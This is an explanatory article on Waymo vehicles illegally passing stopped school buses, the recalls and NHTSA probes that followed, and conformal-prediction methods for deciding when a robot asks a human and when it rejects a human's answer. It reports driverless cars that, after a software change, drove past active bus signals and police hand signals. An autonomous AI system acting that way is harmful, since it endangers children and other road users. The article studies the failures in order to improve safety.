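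On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The software could determine that a car yielding to a school bus was in the bus's way, and make the car drive on to clear the path. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and said there had been no collisions. It had finished installing the fix on 17 November.

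The recall report does not mention remote advice. The fix stops a car from putting "don't obstruct the bus" ahead of "stay still for its signals", but it works only if the car registers that the signals are active. If the Austin car accepted the agent's "No", the fix would not have kept it stopped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA still has to determine what caused these later violations. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, in addition to the 19 in Austin. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Citations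 undercount incidents, though, since the first event in Waymo's own recall report did not lead to one.

It is also hard to compare the cars with human drivers. Waymo said in December 2025 that the fix had made its cars better than people in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, so a city with few reports may simply have few cameras.

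The cars have had similar trouble with other signals to stop. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo declined to give Markey a list of incidents involving remote assistance, calling the information confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common wrong answers like the one on 12 January are.

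### How a robot can decide when to ask

Researchers have developed ways for a robot to decide when to ask, some of which come with a guaranteed error rate. One is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps, including "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns such probabilities into a shortlist:

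1. The designers collect past cases in which they know the right option, and record the probability the model gave it.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate and use these records to set a threshold.
3. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

The same method could help a car judge a bus. Suppose that across 19 past scenes, the lowest probabilities the car gave to the right answer were 12%, 30% and 41%. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the second-lowest value, 30%. The table shows what the car would do in three new scenes.

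| Bus with active signals | Bus without active signals | Not a school bus | Options kept | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 1 | Stays without asking |
| 55% | 35% | 10% | 2 | Asks |
| 4% | 90% | 6% | 1 | Drives on without asking |

The second-lowest value works because, if the new scene is like the old ones, the probability the car assigns to the right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20 scenes. The car drops the right answer only if that probability is the lowest or second lowest, which happens 2 times in 20, or 10%. In general, with N past cases and an error rate ε, the threshold is the kth-lowest probability, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. For a 10% error rate, k is zero with fewer than nine past cases, so the robot has to keep every option.

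The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work. If they are poor, the shortlists get longer and the robot asks for help more often, but the shortlists still include the right answer at the guaranteed rate.

However, the promise covers only the average over all cases. If 1 scene in 1,000 contains a bus with active signals, the car could drop the right answer in every one of them and still meet its 10% limit. A designer can set a separate threshold for such scenes, but needs at least 99 past examples to promise that the car will keep "active signals" on its list in 99% of new ones. The new scenes must also resemble the old ones, and they may not if another city's buses have different lights.

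### The assumption that the human is right

Conformal prediction guarantees that the right answer is usually on the robot's list of options. The robot will do the right thing at the same rate only if the human chooses correctly whenever it asks.

Suppose the car keeps the right answer on its list of options in 900 of 1,000 scenes. It asks the agent for help in 300 scenes, and the right answer is on the list in 280 of them. The agent can only choose from the list. If the agent always picks the right answer when it is available, the car ends up right 900 times. If the agent gets 5% of those 280 wrong, the car is right only 886 times, or 88.6% instead of the promised 90%. Asking more often would not necessarily fix this, because the agent could also get the additional questions wrong.

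In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) let a robot keep adjusting its threshold while it learns from a human's corrections. When the human changed how they did the task, a robot arm became more uncertain, asked for more help and learned the new behaviour faster than with earlier methods. This is useful when the human has good reasons for the change. But the method assumes the human's corrections are right, so a robot could not distinguish an expert with a new preference from one who had started making mistakes.

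*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the human is always right. The human proposes a set of possible answers. The AI then uses one threshold to decide which of those to remove and another to decide which missing answers to add. The designers set the first threshold by how often the AI may remove a right answer, and the second by how often it must add one the human missed. The researchers tested the method on image classification, numerical predictions and medical questions, but not on robots.

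In the Austin case, the agent's "No" would leave two possibilities, a school bus without active signals and something other than a school bus. If the car assigned "active signals" a high enough probability, it would add that answer back, and the conflict between answers would give it a reason to stay where it was. But neither threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be, which matters a great deal for a stopped school bus.

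### How much evidence is enough to reject a "No"?

Suppose that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" in 98% of scenes without them. A "No" is then 49 times as likely without active signals as with them. Suppose also that driving past active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then move only if the probability of active signals is below about 1%. The table shows this probability after one or two "No" answers, if the agent's errors are independent of the car's.

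| Car's probability of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" | After a second "No" from someone who repeats half of the first agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% | 17% |

Under these assumptions, the car should accept a single "No" only if its own probability of active signals is below about a third. Above that, it should refuse to move even if the agent is probably right. If the car's probability is 70%, for example, the agent's "No" is still very probably right, but the 4.5% chance of passing active signals is too high.

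A "Yes" needs much less scrutiny. If it is wrong, the car waits for no reason, so the car can accept it even when its own evidence suggests "No".

Two agents looking at the same glare-filled image may both miss the lights, so the second should see another camera's view or a longer video, and shouldn't know what the first said. At 70%, two answers would be enough for the car to move if they were independent, but not if they shared half their errors.

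If the car would stay stopped even after a "No", asking one person is pointless. It could ask two people or wait. Waiting works well at a school bus because the bus will eventually retract its stop arms and leave, which settles the question without anyone's help.

In other places, waiting may not resolve the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 because a power failure had put the traffic lights out. A car that rejected every human answer there could block the road for hours and end up in a version of the conflict for control. The evidence a car needs to reject an answer should therefore depend on the question. It should need little evidence to reject a "No" about a school bus, and more to reject "this junction is clear" when its sensors show that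 nobody is coming.

The 2% error rate in the example is invented, but Waymo could measure the real one. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and cameras on Austin's buses record vehicles that pass extended stop arms. Matching the logs to the recordings would reveal cases in which an agent answered "No" when the signals were active. To find the full error rate, Waymo would also have to check a sample of the other answers, because the bus cameras don't flag a car that ignored a wrong "No" and stayed stopped. Waymo could also apply learning to defer to the same records to decide which questions to send to a person.

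Splitting the question in two could also make wrong answers easier to catch. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" asks two things, so "No" can mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. If the car asked them separately and the agent answered "No" to whether an obvious school bus was a school bus, there would be good reason to suspect a bad image or a misunderstanding. The agent should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which the car should treat as a reason to stay where it is.
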